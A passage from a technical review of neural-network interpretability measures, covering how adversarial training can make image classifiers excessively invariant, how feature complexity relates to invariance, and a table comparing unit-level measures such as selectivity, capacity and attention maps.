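|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel removed | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Textures shuffled | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

All the networks had made almost no errors while the clue was present. The paper reports that the new loss reduced errors by up to 38 percentage points, but this is relative to the ResNet. Relative to the same invertible network trained in the usual way, the reductions were about 22 and 14 points. Even with the new loss, the networks still relied heavily on the clue.

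### When training for robustness adds invariance

Adversarial training trains a network to give the same answer when an attacker makes small changes to an image. This helps only if the changes don't alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that on MNIST they often do. For example, changing about 20 pixels can turn a 3 into what people read as a 5.

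Distance between images doesn't match differences in meaning. Suppose again that the label is the sign of x₂. The inputs (5, 0.1) and (5, −0.1) have different labels but are only 0.2 apart, while (5, 0.1) and (8, 0.1) share a label and are 3 apart. A classifier that must keep its answer constant within a distance of 0.5 of each of these inputs will get one of the first two wrong. Reducing the distance to 0.05 avoids that mistake but gives no protection against larger harmless changes.

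The researchers built an automated attack that finds the nearest training image of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and moves the original image towards it within a fixed limit. Forty people then labelled the results. The table shows how often networks agreed with people on images whose human label had changed:

| Network | A few pixels changed | Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | By up to 0.4 |
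|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS, a robust design | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, a variant | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, limit of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

Every robust network agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did, though the samples are small because the automated attacks changed people's labels on only 21 to 55 images out of 100. Networks trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often than those trained to resist smaller ones. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data improved agreement, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than one with no defence.

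A proof of robustness didn't stop one network from keeping the original label when people saw a different digit. The proof guaranteed the original label for at least 87% of test images, however an attacker changed the pixels by up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the right label never changes within the 0.4 limit.

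These results are compatible with the finding by Feather and colleagues that adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for people to recognize, because the two tests differ. A metamer matches a photograph's whole representation at some layer and can be any distance from the photograph, while the altered digits stay close to the originals and only have to produce the same final answer. For example, two images with class scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) get the same answer even though their scores differ. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar distinction and cite work showing that, in robust networks, it is hard to find images of different classes with nearly the same scores. Adversarial training can therefore make a network's answers too invariant near the training images while making its representations less invariant.

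### Complexity and attention

The definitions of complexity and invariance leave each free to vary without the other. In the reflection example, all four combinations exist:

| | Invariant to the reflection | Not invariant |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read it from the input | x₁ | x₂ |
| A linear probe can't | ∣x₂∣ | x₁x₂ |

Positive and negative values of x₂ are equally likely, so |x₂| has no linear relationship with x₁ or x₂. The product x₁x₂ also has no linear relationship with either. The features in the bottom row are more complex by the V-information measure because a network has to compute them before a linear probe can read them.

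Tsai and Cox's scores for complexity and invariance can also vary separately. The average-brightness unit and the unit that copies one pixel both score zero for invariance but are at opposite ends of the complexity scale.

No one appears to have measured V-information complexity and invariance for the same features of a trained network. The two might well be correlated in ResNets, because complex features become readable only in late layers, and Lin and colleagues found that invariance rose with depth in ResNet-18. But invariance stayed low at every depth of their vision transformer, so any correlation may depend on the architecture.

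Attention has one logical link with invariance. If an output doesn't depend on part of the input, it is invariant to every change confined to that part, just as x₁ is invariant to any change in x₂. But an output can be invariant to some changes in a part and still depend on it. For example, |x₂| is invariant to the reflection that flips the sign of x₂, but it depends entirely on x₂.

The size of the region that an output depends on doesn't determine whether the output is invariant either. Average brightness depends on every pixel, and a unit that copies the central pixel depends on only one, yet both are exactly invariant to quarter turns. A unit that copies a corner pixel also depends on only one pixel but isn't invariant. A blank area in a gradient map shows only that very small changes there have no effect, so it is weaker evidence of invariance than true independence would be. It also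 appears that no one has tested whether trained networks with more invariant units tend to depend on larger or smaller regions.

### The measures side by side

A constant and an untrained network are useful controls for any of these measures. A measure that gives a constant a good score can also score a dead unit as useful. If an untrained network scores as well as a trained one, the score is not evidence of learning. "Unknown" marks comparisons that seem to have no clear published result.

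| Measure | What it needs | Score of a constant | Untrained network | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized variance | Transformations | 1, by rule | Unknown | If low, the transformations change the unit less than a new input does |
| Firing-rate score | Transformations and a search for preferred inputs | 1 if it always fires, undefined if it never does | Unknown | If high, the unit keeps firing when its preferred inputs are transformed |
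| Specialization | Labels for category and viewpoint | 0 before rescaling, undefined after it | Unknown | If high, the unit prefers one category and responds evenly to it across the viewpoints tested |
| Class selectivity index | Labels | 0 | Lower than after one epoch, in ResNet-50 | If high, the average response is greatest for one class, though the unit may miss most of its members |
| Average precision | Labels | The class's share of the inputs | Unknown | If high, the unit ranks members of the class above other inputs |
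| Network Dissection | Labelled regions | 0 | Unknown | If high, the unit's active region overlaps a labelled concept |
| Monosemanticity score | A second network to judge similarity | Undefined | Unknown | If high, the inputs that activate the unit resemble one another |
| Tsai and Cox's selectivity | Search | The maximum, if the constant is positive | Near 0 with one layer, higher with two | If high, the response falls at a different rate from a weighted sum's |
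| Tsai and Cox's complexity | Search | Arbitrary | Higher with two layers than with one | If high, the preferred image contains many different waves |
| V-information complexity | Linear probes at every layer | 1, the maximum | Unknown | If high, linear probes can read the feature only in late layers, or not at all |
| Inversion | Weights and a search, or a trained decoder | An arbitrary or average image | Random layers can preserve much of an image | If accurate, this method can recover the input with the help of its prior |
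| Collision test | Many pairs of inputs | Every pair collides | Almost certainly no collisions in a standard language model | If there are no collisions, the tested inputs remain distinct |
| Manifold capacity | Inputs grouped by object | No two objects can be separated | Improves very little from layer to layer | If high, a plane can sort many objects into arbitrary groups |
| Feature capacity | Feature directions, from the weights or a dictionary | 0 | Unknown | If high, the feature's direction overlaps little with the others |
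| Memorization capacity | Training on random data | 0 bits | About 0 bits | If high, the model can store a lot of arbitrary data |
| Attention map | Weights, or repeated masking | Blank, for gradients | Some methods still outline the object | If masking confirms the map, the output depends on the highlighted parts |

V-information complexity is 1 minus the average V-information across layers. A feature that never varies has no V-information at any layer, so it gets the highest score, 1. Anyone averaging this score or Tsai and Cox's selectivity over a layer should therefore remove dead units first.
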